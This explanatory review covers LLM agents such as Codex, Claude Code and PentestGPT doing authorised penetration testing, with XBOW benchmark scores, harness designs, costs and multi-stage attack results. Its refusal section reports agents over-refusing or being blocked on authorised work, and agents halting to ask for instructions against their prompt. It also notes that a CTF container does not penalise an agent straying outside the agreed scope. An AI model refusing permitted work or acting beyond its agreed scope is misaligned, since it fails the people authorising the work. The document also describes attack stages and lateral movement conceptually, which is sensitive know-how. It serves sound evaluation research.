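# LLM agents as penetration testers: performance, need for human guidance, and refusals

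## What a penetration test is and what an LLM agent does in one

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses and report them to the owner. Organisations pay for them because a successful break-in shows which weaknesses matter and how far an intruder could get. The work is slow and requires scarce skills, and since about 2023 researchers and companies have tried to automate parts of it with large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM agent is a model that repeatedly runs commands on a computer, reads the results and chooses its next step. Some agents are built only for security work, while others are ordinary programming assistants, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, that people use for penetration testing. Their value to defenders depends on how much they find, how much human direction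 they need, and how often they refuse work that the system's owner has authorised.

### Scans, penetration tests and puzzles

A vulnerability scan is cheaper and shallower than a penetration test. A scanner identifies the software on a machine, looks it up in a database of known flaws and lists the matches. In *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) warn that scanners often report flaws that do not exist. Scanners also rate each flaw separately, so they miss cases where several minor weaknesses add up to a serious one. A penetration tester exploits a flaw to prove it exists, then looks for ways to combine it with others. This work takes expertise and can disable the system being tested. Scarfone and colleagues therefore think one penetration test a year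 may be enough, with regular scans in between.

A capture-the-flag exercise (CTF) uses the same techniques as a penetration test, but on a system made deliberately vulnerable. The organisers plant a flaw and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. Whoever produces the string has exploited the flaw. Training platforms such as HackTheBox and VulnHub offer whole practice machines, and much of the research on LLM agents relies on CTF tasks or similar ones.

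### From the scope to the report

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, though they add that other divisions would do as well.

During planning, before any testing, the client and the testers agree on a scope and rules of engagement. Under the Penetration Testing Execution Standard's *Pre-engagement Interactions*, the scope defines what the testers will test and the rules define how. NIST (2008) describes the rules as detailed guidelines and constraints set before the test begins. Its template covers the addresses that testers may touch, an "exclude list" of systems they may not, the hours of testing, the permitted tools, and the storage and destruction of data. It also covers when to stop, for instance if a test disrupts the network or a real attacker appears during it. The leader of the test team and the client's senior management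 sign the rules.

In the discovery phase, the testers first find out which machines respond, what services they run, and which versions of those services. Then they compare the results with databases of known flaws and with their own experience. Searching by hand is much slower than scanning, but it can find new or obscure flaws that a scanner misses.

In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the suspected flaws. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, but it lets the testers see new parts of the network, so they return to the discovery phase from there. Testers simulating an outsider may start with only a range of addresses, while those simulating an insider usually start with an ordinary employee's access.

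Throughout the test, testers log each command with its time and the tool they used, so the client can distinguish their actions from a real intruder's. If they gain administrator rights on a critical system, they tell the client immediately. They also remove false positives and look for root causes, such as routinely installing patches late. The final report lists each weakness with a risk rating and a recommended remedy. The client then fixes the weaknesses and should retest the system to confirm the fixes work.

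### The main classes of web flaw

Most of the studies of coding agents use web applications as targets. Five classes of flaw come up again and again:

- Injection: the application passes a visitor's input to a database or operating system, which executes part of it as a command.
- Broken access control: the application fails to enforce users' permissions, in the definition of eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, so that one customer can, say, open another's orders.
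- Cross-site scripting: an attacker's script gets into a web page and runs in another visitor's browser.
- Server-side request forgery: an attacker induces the server to send requests on their behalf, often to systems that outsiders cannot reach.
- Misconfiguration: the software may be sound, but its settings leave it open, frequently because nobody changed an insecure default.

The boundaries between vulnerability categories change over time. OWASP, a foundation that publishes a widely used ranking of web risks, now counts cross-site scripting as a form of injection. Its 2025 edition merged server-side request forgery into broken access control, which CPO Magazine reports is again the top category, and moved misconfiguration up to second place, according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026). Researchers do not always follow these groupings, so success rates "on injection" from two studies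 may cover different flaws.

### The agent loop

*Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple agent that illustrates how the process works. It starts with a prompt, which is text that gives the model its role, its task, the available tools and the conditions for stopping. The model outputs an action, either a terminal command or a short program, and a reason for it. The software around the model runs the action against the target, then adds the action, the reason and the resulting output to a record. The model receives the whole record each time it picks the next action. The loop ends when the agent outputs the flag or the string GIVE_UP, or after 50 steps.

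The record is the agent's working memory, and its size is limited because a model can only process so much text at once. When the record grows too long, the model has to summarise it, and details can be lost. Even without this loss, an agent can be slow to follow up on a useful finding. In one run, the agent confirmed at step 9 that a shop's website would show any order to anyone who asked for it by number. It then spent six steps on unrelated guesses before returning to the orders, and it reached the flag at step 22.

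The harness is everything in the agent except the model: the tools, memory, prompts and limits. Bouchari and colleagues tried three harnesses. In the simplest, one "executor" did all the work. The second added an evaluator, another use of the model that scores each proposed action and can send it back. The third also added a planner that first explores the target and drafts a plan. With the simplest harness, replacing OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 raised the number of solved tasks from 9 to 19 out of 30. Adding the evaluator and planner left the number at 19 but made success more consistent from run to run.

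A coding agent such as Claude Code comes with a harness designed for programming. It can read and edit files and run commands, which is most of what an agent needs to attack a web application. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) argues that researchers who build a specialised system should compare it with a "plain-agent baseline", the score of an unmodified coding agent that uses the same model. Without this comparison, designers can easily credit their harness with gains that came from the model.

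### How much a person does

PentestGPT, one of the first serious attempts, relies on a person to run each command and feed the result back. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *PentestGPT* that the models of the day managed single steps quite well but lost track of earlier discoveries and focused on whatever had come up last, so they split the work into three modules. One keeps a tree of finished and pending tasks, another turns the next task into exact commands, and a third condenses the output of the tools. On a benchmark of 13 practice machines, which the team divided into 182 sub-tasks, PentestGPT completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 used directly. It also solved 4 of 10 further HackTheBox machines.

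It is hard to say how much of this the model did. *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* (2024) points to a demonstration in which PentestGPT's author carried out some of the steps independently. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) write that studies in the field do not standardise human help, so their results are not comparable, and a system that does well with an expert may do poorly with a novice.

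With more autonomy, the agent runs its own commands and a person approves or corrects them. In *From Capabilities to Performance*, Huang, Dave and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this human involvement by counting interventions, mostly with models of the GPT-4 generation. On password attacks, PentestGPT needed 11 interventions, while PenHeal, a rival system that divides the work differently, needed one. A low count does not always mean success, since all six systems recorded zero interventions on attacks that intercept traffic between two machines and failed at them.

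In the most automated setups, nobody intervenes once the run has started. Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) report in *APT-Agent* that their fully automated system succeeded in 84.29% of end-to-end attacks, compared with 18.57% for PentestGPT under matched conditions. These figures come from the system's own developers, but the direction of the difference is plausible. Wang and colleagues likewise found that off-the-shelf Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, outperformed all the earlier systems they tested and needed the least help.

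Even then, a person has chosen the target and written the prompt. If the prompt names the suspect page or explains the method, the agent has had guidance. Autonomy during the run is separate from guidance before it, so a study can allow no human help during the run and still give the agent a lot of guidance beforehand.

### Refusals and things that look like them

An agent may stop because of a refusal, where the model declines all or part of the task. It may also stop because of a provider block, where a filter run by the model's provider cuts off the request or the answer, regardless of what the model would have done. Either counts as an over-refusal if the work was legitimate. The two look much alike to the tester, but they need different remedies because the filter is separate software from the model.

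Failure can look like a refusal or a need for human guidance. In the experiment by Bouchari and colleagues, the string GIVE_UP reads like a refusal, but it was the agents' way to exit challenges that seemed unsolvable. The evaluator also rejected some proposed actions because of their quality, not because they were forbidden. The agents failed every cross-site scripting challenge because they had no browser to run scripts in, although the planner recognised the flaw each time.

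An evaluation that reports only the share of solved tasks scores all these cases as zero. Telling them apart requires reading the transcripts, and some will still be unclear. For example, if an agent explores a target competently but then offers a vague plan instead of an exploit, the transcript may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back.

### What the scores measure

Pass@1 is the share of tasks that an agent solves in one attempt, averaged over the runs if researchers run each task several times. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. Bouchari and colleagues ran their simplest GPT-5 agent three times on each of 30 tasks. It succeeded in 45 of the 90 runs, so its pass@1 was 50%. It solved 19 of the 30 tasks at least once, so its pass@3 was 63%. The version with a planner and evaluator had the same pass@3 but succeeded in 53 runs, so its pass@1 was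 59%.

It helps to check whether a headline figure is pass@1 or pass@k. Bouchari and colleagues report 19 of 30 for both Claude Code and their own agents, but they could afford only one run per task for Claude Code, so its score is pass@1 while theirs is pass@3. The tie therefore makes their agents look better relative to Claude Code than they are. Claude Code also ran on a different model, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the harness even with equal runs. Pass@k suits tasks where success is easy to recognize, such as capturing a flag. On a client's network, somebody would have to go through all k sets of results to find the good one.

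Cost per solved task is total spending, including failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks solved. In the same experiment, Claude Code cost an average of $1.26 per challenge, or about $2 per solved challenge. Deng and colleagues paid OpenAI $131.50 in fees for the ten HackTheBox machines, or about $33 for each of the four that PentestGPT solved. That figure excludes the time of the person who ran the commands.

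The share of valid findings is the fraction of reported weaknesses that a reviewer confirms as real. It matters to security teams because they have to investigate every false alarm. Benchmarks rarely report it. Deng and colleagues, for example, could not measure false positives because their benchmark included no harmless targets.

CTF scores are popular partly because a program can check a flag by comparing two strings, without expert judgement. The target also runs in an isolated container, which anyone can restart in the same state and the agent can break without harming anyone. Wang and colleagues still excluded HackTheBox-style puzzles from their evaluation, partly because such puzzles reward tricks and partly because models have probably seen published solutions in training. They instead sampled 120 deliberately vulnerable containers from a public collection and tracked progress through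 eleven milestones.

CTF scores leave out much of the work in a penetration test. Bouchari and colleagues drew their tasks from the XBOW benchmark, a public set of web challenges, and gave the agent the address of a single application and told it that the application contained a flaw. That removes most of the reconnaissance, although *Towards Automated Penetration Testing* reports that information gathering is the part practitioners most want to automate. There are usually no defenders who might notice the attack and respond, whereas clients often commission a test partly to find out whether their staff would notice. A lone container also has no neighbouring systems, so an agent that would stray outside the agreed scope on a real network loses no points for it. The agent submits only a string, whereas a client would expect a report explaining what is wrong, how serious it is and how to fix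 it.

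## Benchmark tests of coding agents on web challenges

The XBOW benchmark is the closest the field has to a common test for automated web penetration testing. XBOW, a company that sells an automated penetration tester, released the 104 challenges in 2024. Each is a small web application with a planted flaw and a hidden flag, and together they cover 26 categories of flaw. Developers of specialised systems often quote an XBOW score as evidence that their design works, but many of them change the model as well as the design.

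In *Baselines Before Architecture* (July 2026), Ananda Dhakal, Krish Neupane and Aarjan Chaudhary of Kroda Labs tried to separate the two. They ran ordinary coding agents on all 104 challenges and compared the results with the published scores of specialised systems that used the same models.

### How the runs worked

For each challenge, the researchers started the target's container and planted a new random flag, so that a model couldn't benefit from having memorised an old one. They then started the agent in an isolated workspace on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The agent could reach the target's web address, but not the host machine or the software running the containers, where it might have found the flag without exploiting anything. Each run had a hard spending limit ($0.75 with GPT-5) and counted as solved only if the correct flag appeared in the transcript.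 The researchers ran every combination of agent and model on the whole benchmark twice.

### Codex, OpenCode and Pi on GPT-5

The first comparison changed only the agent, running GPT-5 in each of three open-source coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, OpenCode and Pi. The table also includes the later Codex runs on newer models.

| Agent and model | Solved in first pass | Solved in second pass | Solved in both | Solved at least once | Cost per pass |
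|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 59 | 81 | $27.71 |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 44 | 67 | $11.93 |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 39 | 65 | $12.00 |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 74 | 92 | $50.49 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 99 | $69.53 |

Codex on GPT-5 solved 70 challenges (67.3%) in each of two passes. It solved 59 challenges in both passes, 11 only in the first and 11 only in the second, so it solved 81 at least once. Its result changed between passes on 22 challenges, which the equal totals don't show.

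In the first pass, Codex solved 13 more challenges than OpenCode and 12 more than Pi. Dhakal and colleagues checked these gaps with McNemar's test, which takes only the challenges that one agent solved and the other didn't, and estimates how likely such an uneven split would be by chance. Both gaps were statistically significant (p = 0.015 and p = 0.023). So the harness makes a difference even among agents not designed for security work, though some of Codex's lead may come from OpenAI having built it around its own models.

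Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much per pass, partly because OpenCode and Pi gave up sooner on challenges they failed. The researchers conclude that Codex's extra exploration led to more solves. That seems right, but Codex may not be the better buy. A team could run OpenCode four times for the price of two Codex passes, and the experiment does not show whether four passes would have beaten 81.

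### Newer models in the same agent

Codex then ran with the same default prompt on two newer models. Its average rose from 67.3% on GPT-5 to 79.8% on GPT-5.2 and 92.3% on GPT-5.5. It also became more consistent, with 22 flips between passes on GPT-5, 18 on GPT-5.2 and 6 on GPT-5.5. Consistency may matter more than the average to a security team, which would have to sort through the results of repeated runs.

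GPT-5.5 also needed less trial and error. Over two passes, it processed 102.9 million tokens (the units of text that models read and write), compared with 183.7 million for GPT-5. Its median run took 54 seconds, down from 165 for GPT-5.

The next table gives Codex's average success rate over the two passes for each class of flaw, rounded to whole percentages. The rows are sorted by the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, largest first. Many challenges are labeled with several classes, so they count in more than one row.

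| Class of flaw | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template injection | 50% | 81% | 92% | 13 |
| Unrestricted file upload | 50% | 67% | 92% | 6 |
| Insecure deserialisation | 50% | 67% | 83% | 6 |
| Command injection | 68% | 86% | 100% | 11 |
| Default credentials | 58% | 72% | 89% | 18 |
| Access to other users' records by number | 70% | 87% | 100% | 15 |
| Cross-site scripting | 72% | 93% | 96% | 23 |
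| SQL injection | 75% | 92% | 92% | 6 |
| Local file inclusion | 58% | 50% | 75% | 6 |
| Information disclosure | 75% | 83% | 92% | 6 |
| Privilege escalation | 75% | 82% | 89% | 14 |
| Business logic | 79% | 71% | 86% | 7 |

The largest gains came in template injection, where the server treats a visitor's text as part of the page's own code, and in file upload. The success rate for deserialisation, where the server rebuilds data objects that a visitor may have altered, rose by about 33 percentage points. The apparent setbacks on GPT-5.2 in business logic and local file inclusion mean very little, because each amounts to a single attempt. The seven business-logic challenges were each run twice, so the fall from 79% to 71% is one fewer success in 14 attempts.

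The cross-site scripting row is hard to reconcile with the experiment by Bouchari and colleagues, whose agents failed all three such challenges. They concluded that the agents failed because they had no browser, but Codex on GPT-5 solved most of the 23 without a dedicated browser tool. A missing browser may well explain some failures, but it is not a general barrier. One of Bouchari's transcripts suggests another cause. The agent had found a way past the page's filter by step 31, then spent the rest of the run searching image files for the flag.

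They also found that their agents consistently missed business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in an application's rules, such as an order process that lets a customer skip payment. The agents kept looking for standard technical flaws instead of working out how the application was supposed to behave. Codex did much better on these flaws, but the samples, one of three challenges and the other of seven, are too small to conclude much from the difference.

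### What failed runs cost

A solved run with Codex on GPT-5 cost $0.150 on average, and a failed run cost $0.505. Each pass had 70 of the former and 34 of the latter:

- Solved: 70 × $0.150 = $10.50
- Failed: 34 × $0.505 = $17.17

About a third of the challenges therefore accounted for 62% of the spending, and the cost per solved challenge was about 40 cents ($27.71 ÷ 70), not 15 cents.

By the same calculation, failures took about 59% of the budget on GPT-5.2. The share dropped to 40% on GPT-5.5, but only because there were so few failures, as each one cost $3.474, eight times as much as a success.

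MAPTA, a specialised system on GPT-5, shows the same pattern. David and Gervais (2025), in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, report a median cost of $0.073 for solved challenges and $0.357 for failures. About 95% of successful runs needed no more than 40 tool calls, and they suggest stopping a run after about 40 calls, $0.30 or 300 seconds without significant progress. They point out that hard challenges cause both the long runs and the failures, so the length of a run is not itself the cause of failure.

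A stopping rule matters more outside the benchmark, because every XBOW target contains a flaw but many pages on a client's site don't, and an agent can't tell in advance which ones do. David and Gervais also gave MAPTA the source code of ten popular open-source applications. The average assessment cost $3.67, about 18 times the XBOW average. MAPTA reported 19 vulnerabilities, at about $2 each, in six of the applications and none in the other four. It is unclear whether those four were sound or MAPTA missed something.

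### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues call the gap between a specialised system and a plain coding agent the architecture residual:

residual = published score of the specialised system − average score of the plain agent on the closest matching model

The residual for MAPTA on GPT-5 is 76.9 − 67.3 = 9.6 percentage points, or ten challenges. For PentestGPT V2, the successor to PentestGPT, it is 85.0 − 79.8 = 5.2 points on GPT-5.2, or about five challenges. On the study's own scale, a residual of up to 5 points means the two systems are "practically comparable", while one between 5 and 15 means the architecture may help.

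The MAPTA figure probably does not measure the performance of MAPTA's full multi-agent design, in which a coordinator plans, "sandbox" agents carry out the work, and a validation agent reruns each exploit to confirm it. On XBOW, David and Gervais used only the coordinator, with one tool for running commands and another for running Python programs, and treated the flag as confirmation. The extra ten challenges therefore cannot have come from dividing the work among agents.

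The explanation may be more mundane. MAPTA used GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting, while Codex used it at medium. MAPTA also received the challenge descriptions, which occasionally hinted at the flaw, while Dhakal and colleagues mention giving Codex only the target's address. Still, MAPTA was cheaper. It solved 80 challenges for $21.38, while Codex took two passes and cost $55.42 to reach 81.

PentestGPT V2's 85% was the best of three trials, and its mean was 83%, according to the text of *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), although a table caption in the paper describes the results as means. The Codex score of 79.8% is also a mean, so PentestGPT V2's lead is 3.2 points, which falls in the "practically comparable" band. With extended reasoning switched off, PentestGPT V2 scored 76% on GPT-5.2, below plain Codex. Dhakal and colleagues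 state the reasoning setting only for their GPT-5 runs, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

The flips give a rough estimate of how much scores vary by chance. If an agent has probability p of solving a challenge, two passes disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance that the challenge adds to a pass's total. Codex's 22 flips with GPT-5 therefore imply a variance of about 11, or a standard deviation of about 3.3 challenges. If MAPTA's score varied as much, its lead of ten challenges is about 2.5 standard errors and unlikely to be luck. PentestGPT V2's lead of about three challenges is only 1.3 standard errors, so it could easily be luck.

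Older specialised systems do much worse by this measure. Deng and colleagues ran five of them on the same benchmark with GPT-5, and they scored between 40% and 49%, even counting the best of three trials. Plain Codex averaged 67.3%, so their residuals are about −18 to −27 points. On GPT-5.2 the best older system reached 61%, about 19 points below Codex. Deng's team ran its rivals with default settings, and the original developers might have got better results, though 18 points is a lot to recover by tuning.

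The older designs' scores also moved closer together as models improved, ranging from 27% to 39% on GPT-4o but from 40% to 49% on GPT-5. Deng and colleagues explain that many of the designs' features compensated for weaknesses that newer models no longer have, such as a short memory or poor knowledge of security tools. This is a good reason to doubt any harness tested on only one generation of model.

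With Claude Opus 4.5, however, the specialised harness PentestGPT V2 averaged 89%, while Claude Code solved 19 (63%) of the 30 XBOW challenges that Bouchari and colleagues selected. Those 30 may be harder than the full set of 104, so the gap does not isolate the effect of the harness. Running Opus 4.5 on all 104 without a specialised harness would show whether such harnesses help Claude more than they seem to help GPT.

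### What a specialised harness may add

Deng and colleagues built up PentestGPT V2 one component at a time, using GPT-5.2. With only a command line and a simple prompt, the model solved 54% of the challenges. After three additions, it solved 85%.

The first, worth 14 points, was a layer of fixed interfaces to 38 security tools, with documentation. The layer checks each command before running it and converts the output into a standard form, so the agent wastes fewer steps on bad syntax.

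A planner added 9 points. It keeps a tree of possible attacks and gives each branch a difficulty score:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

H is the estimated number of remaining steps, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other branches. E is the strength of the evidence, from 0.3 for speculation to 1 for a verified exploit. C is the share of the model's working memory already in use, and S is the success rate on that branch so far. If the score is above 0.6, the agent gathers more information. If it is below 0.3, the agent attempts the exploit, and in between the model decides which to do. For example, a branch that looks long (H = 0.9) and depends on a plausible guess (E = 0.5), with memory 30% full (C = 0.3) and one attempt in four successful (S = 0.25), scores 0.27 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.15 = 0.63, so the agent should gather more information. The planner drops a branch that still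 scores above 0.8 after three attempts, whereas a plain coding agent has no such rule and can use its whole budget on one unproductive branch.

The last 8 points came from storing discoveries, such as passwords, in a database outside the model's working memory. This should help because models get worse at using information as their working memory fills up. In the team's own test, accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the memory was 60% full, and to 61% when it was 80% full.

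These gains from specialised engineering total 31 points over the 54% scored with a bare command line. Plain Codex, a general coding harness, scored 79.8% with the same model, about 26 points above that baseline. A general harness apparently provides most of the same benefit, so a researcher who compares only against a bare command line will wrongly attribute the whole gain to the security features.

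Better planning can still save money. When Bouchari and colleagues added a planner and evaluator to their simplest agent, the cost per challenge fell from $0.90 to $0.59, though the average run took nearly three times as long. The planner failed to identify the flaw in seven of 30 challenges, and the agent failed to exploit it in only four of the other 23. So identifying the flaw was the larger obstacle, and a harness that improved only exploitation would not have helped much.

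*Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested five open-source agents on 50 vulnerabilities, giving them the correct facts about the target so that a failed search could not hide an ability to exploit. No design was best at everything. Designs with separate agents did better on long sequences such as deserialisation, a single agent did better on short injections, and graph-based designs did better on access-control flaws that involve several user sessions. An overall score may therefore hide differences in what each harness does well. The choice of harness may also matter more for attacks with several stages, where an agent has more to remember and more ways to go wrong.

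### Agents that use a browser

A browser is the most obvious tool that a command-line agent lacks. AWE, a specialised system on Claude Sonnet 4, uses one to check whether its exploits work. *AWE* (2026) reports that the system solved 54 of the 104 XBOW challenges, compared with MAPTA's 80, although it was quicker and did better on some kinds of injection. Because MAPTA used GPT-5, the comparison is weak evidence of the browser's value. Nobody has published a score for a plain agent on Sonnet 4, which would be needed to measure how much AWE adds to the model's performance.

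Models given control of the whole screen have performed badly so far. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 web challenges from competitions held between 2013 and 2023 to test agents that look at screenshots and operate a mouse and keyboard. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved four (11.1%), and GPT-5 solved three (8.3%).

GPT-5 did far better on XBOW through Codex, but XBOW has different challenges, and Ren and colleagues did not run a command-line agent on theirs. They doubt that the screen itself was the problem, because giving the agents a text description of each page's layout made no significant difference. The agents could usually read the page, but they ran scanner after scanner without following up on the results. With only 36 challenges, each solve adds 2.8 percentage points to a model's score, so the ranking of models means little. Most of the models date from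 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may control a screen much better.

### Contamination, repairs, budgets and refusals

The XBOW challenges have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. XBOW has published no official solutions, and David and Gervais found none online in 2025. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) explains that the benchmark data also contain canary strings, distinctive markers meant to help developers keep the material out of training. These work only if developers look for them. However, the benchmark's files label each challenge with its type of flaw, and Bouchari and colleagues have since released the records of their agents' runs.

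Random flags prevent a model from submitting a memorized flag, but it could still have memorized where the flaw is. This makes the rise from 67.3% to 92.3% especially hard to interpret, because the benchmark has had more time to enter each newer model's training data. GPT-5.5's shorter runs could also reflect either skill or memorization. Dhakal and colleagues recommend testing on unpublished targets or altered versions of the existing ones, but have not done so.

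The benchmark's age also makes scores harder to compare. Outdated software forced David and Gervais to repair 43 of the 104 targets, and Dhakal and colleagues repaired about 40 in their own copy. The two copies are not identical, and a repair can make a challenge easier or harder. Dhakal's team also did not rerun MAPTA or PentestGPT V2 on its own equipment. MAPTA leads by ten challenges, and small differences among the roughly 40 repaired targets could account for some of that lead.

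The spending limit per challenge rose from $0.75 for GPT-5 to $1.50 for GPT-5.2 and $5.00 for GPT-5.5. When the researchers counted only the GPT-5.5 solves that cost $0.75 or less, they still found 89, more than GPT-5 solved in two passes combined, so the larger budget does not explain most of the gain over GPT-5. At $1.50, the count was 93, compared with 92 for GPT-5.2. The paper leaves unclear whether the 93 pools both passes, but if it does, the larger budget may explain much of the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

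GPT-5.5 is the newest model scored in any of these studies. Later models can improve only slightly on its score, since only five challenges remained unsolved after both passes. XBOW is now more useful for checking cost and consistency than for ranking the strongest models.

Dhakal and colleagues did not separate refusals and provider blocks from other failures, but the scores set an upper limit on how many runs failed because of a refusal. Codex on GPT-5.5 failed 8 of 104 challenges in each pass, so the limit is 8 runs per pass. The true number is probably lower, because a refusal at the start costs almost nothing and these failures averaged $3.47. The limit is much higher for OpenCode and Pi, which failed about half their runs at a cost of only 17 cents each. Some of those failures may have been refusals, or the agents may have tried and not found a solution.

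## Benchmark tests of attacks with several stages

An XBOW challenge ends once the agent has exploited one flaw in one application. On an organisation's network, such a flaw is usually only a way in. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2017 breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau. The attackers broke into two web servers through a flaw that had been public for two months. They found plain-text passwords on one of the servers and used them to enter the database servers and copy data from 48 databases.

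An agent attempting a similar attack has to keep track of which machines it has found, which passwords work where, which connections are still open, and which machines can reach which others. All of this changes during the attack. A password may expire, a connection may drop, and each newly compromised machine may expose a part of the network the agent couldn't see before.

### Why success on single steps does not carry over

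Suppose an attack takes n steps, the agent completes each one with probability p, and any failure ends the attack. The chance of completing the whole attack is pⁿ. An agent with p = 0.9 would do well on a test of single steps, but it would complete a 32-step attack only 3.4% of the time (0.9³²). To succeed half the time, it would need a p of about 0.979.

In a real attack, an agent can retry a failed step or look for another route, but its mistakes carry over to later steps. If it records the wrong machine for a password, it may fail several steps later for no obvious reason.

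Mistakes of this kind are common, according to a review of 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 by five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino. Markovic's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026) reports their finding that agents often lose track of machines, identities, passwords, sessions and routes between stages. Agents rely on outdated information or attach it to the wrong machine. They also accept plausible output as proof that an action worked, recover poorly when an action fails, and pass their errors on to other agents. The researchers attribute most failures of lateral movement (getting from one compromised machine to the next) to an outdated picture of the network.

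The evidence is thinner for some stages than others. Only five of the studies covered persistence, or keeping access to a system over time. The researchers also propose a reference design for agents, with seven attack stages and two layers that span them all, but nobody has tested it as a working system.

Earlier experiments fit this diagnosis. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested four models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the largest Llama 3 model, as autonomous attackers. All of them could map the network, but most runs did not get past the early stages. *VulnBot* (2025) found that open models had often forgotten machines they had scanned by the time they tried to exploit them.

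### PentestEval: scoring each stage separately

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on separate stages of an attack. It used 12 vulnerable web systems based on real incidents, and security experts worked out the correct answer for each stage. At each stage, the models received the experts' answer to the previous one, so an early mistake could not lower a later score.

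| Stage | Measure | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.29 |
| Discarding those that don't apply | Overlap with the experts' list | 0.55 |
| Choosing what to exploit next | Rank correlation with the experts | 0.25 |
| Writing an exploit | Share that worked | 0.26 |
| Repairing a faulty exploit | Share of errors corrected | 0.60 |

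Overlap is the number of weaknesses on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a model lists ten weaknesses, the experts list eight, and four appear on both lists, the overlap is 4/14, or 0.29. The rank correlation is 1 if the model puts the weaknesses in the same order as the experts and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Yang and colleagues also give an overall average of 0.41, but it is hard to interpret because it combines overlaps, correlations and success rates.

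The low score for choosing what to exploit next matters most for attacks with several stages. The models tended to judge each weakness separately by its likely effect, which undervalues a weakness that is useful mainly for reaching another, such as a weak password that gives access to a page with a more serious flaw. About half the mistakes in discarding weaknesses came from misreading version ranges written in mathematical symbols, although the models understood the same ranges in words.

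Yang and colleagues then ran whole attacks, using GPT-4o in every system. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of attempts when human experts operated it and 31% when an agent replaced them. VulnBot and PentestAgent, which were designed to be fully autonomous, succeeded in 6% and 3%. The review of 111 studies cites the 31% figure as evidence that success at individual stages doesn't carry over to whole attacks. It is fair evidence for the models of the time, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents.

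### Claude Code on 120 targets

The Northwestern University study by Wang and colleagues used a more recent model, Sonnet 4.5, and measured how far each agent got through eleven milestones. The first is a successful scan, the third is locating the exploitable flaw, the fifth is exploiting it, and the seventh is obtaining a shell, an interactive command line on the target. Later milestones cover administrator rights, lateral movement and stolen credentials. The 120 targets came from Vulhub, a public collection of vulnerable applications, with identifying names removed so that agents wouldn't recognise them.

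Every system received the same starting prompt and no hints. PentestGPT, which normally relies on a person, rarely got past the first milestone. PentestAgent, which searches the web for published exploits, reached the fourth. Claude Code still performed well at the seventh. OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist barely got beyond scanning, and they often stopped to ask for instructions despite being told not to.

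The Codex result probably reflects its model, o4-mini, more than Codex itself, since Codex on GPT-5.5 solved over 90% of XBOW. Claude Code also failed when Wang and colleagues ran it on o4-mini. But Sonnet 4.5 did just as badly in another harness, Open Interpreter. Neither combination reached the third milestone on any target. Sonnet 4.5's result seems surprising for a strong model. One possible reason is that the agents sometimes waited for a person to choose the next step, which could end the run in a test without human help.

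Wang and colleagues also found three weaknesses in Claude Code. It didn't keep to a plan and might download an exploit, then drop it to pursue something unrelated. It skipped steps in longer chains of reasoning and missed clues that an experienced tester would notice, such as a web address format that indicates which software a site runs. It wrote its own scripts where specialised security tools would have been faster and more reliable.

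In one run against an old version of ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between applications, Claude Code's first scans failed because they needed administrator rights. It could have rerun them with those rights, but it instead wrote its own scanner, searched a few ranges of ports at a time, and switched repeatedly between lines of attack. It took 26 steps to break in.

### CheckMate: taking the plan out of the model

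CheckMate, the system that Wang and colleagues built in response, broke into the same target in three steps. It uses classical planning, an older AI technique in which every action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can run, and effects, the facts that are true afterwards. For example, identifying the application on a server is an effect of one action and a precondition for using any tool designed for that application. CheckMate works in a loop:

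1. The planner compares the known facts with each action's preconditions and lists the actions that are possible.
2. The model chooses one of them.
3. An LLM agent carries it out, following a prepared prompt that specifies the tool and the form of the command.
4. The planner records the effects. If nobody could have predicted them, as with the results of a scan, the model reads the output and converts it into facts.

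Traditional planners need a full description of the target before they start, which a penetration tester doesn't have. The fourth step removes that requirement. The model still makes choices and interprets results, but it no longer has to remember the whole plan.

CheckMate obtained a shell in 88% of its attempts, and Wang and colleagues report that it improved on Claude Code's success rate by over 20%. On 20 targets that both systems could solve, CheckMate averaged $0.68 and 7.75 minutes, which were 53% and 54% lower than Claude Code's averages. This implies about $1.45 and 17 minutes for Claude Code. When the team ran each task three times, CheckMate succeeded every time, while Claude Code failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

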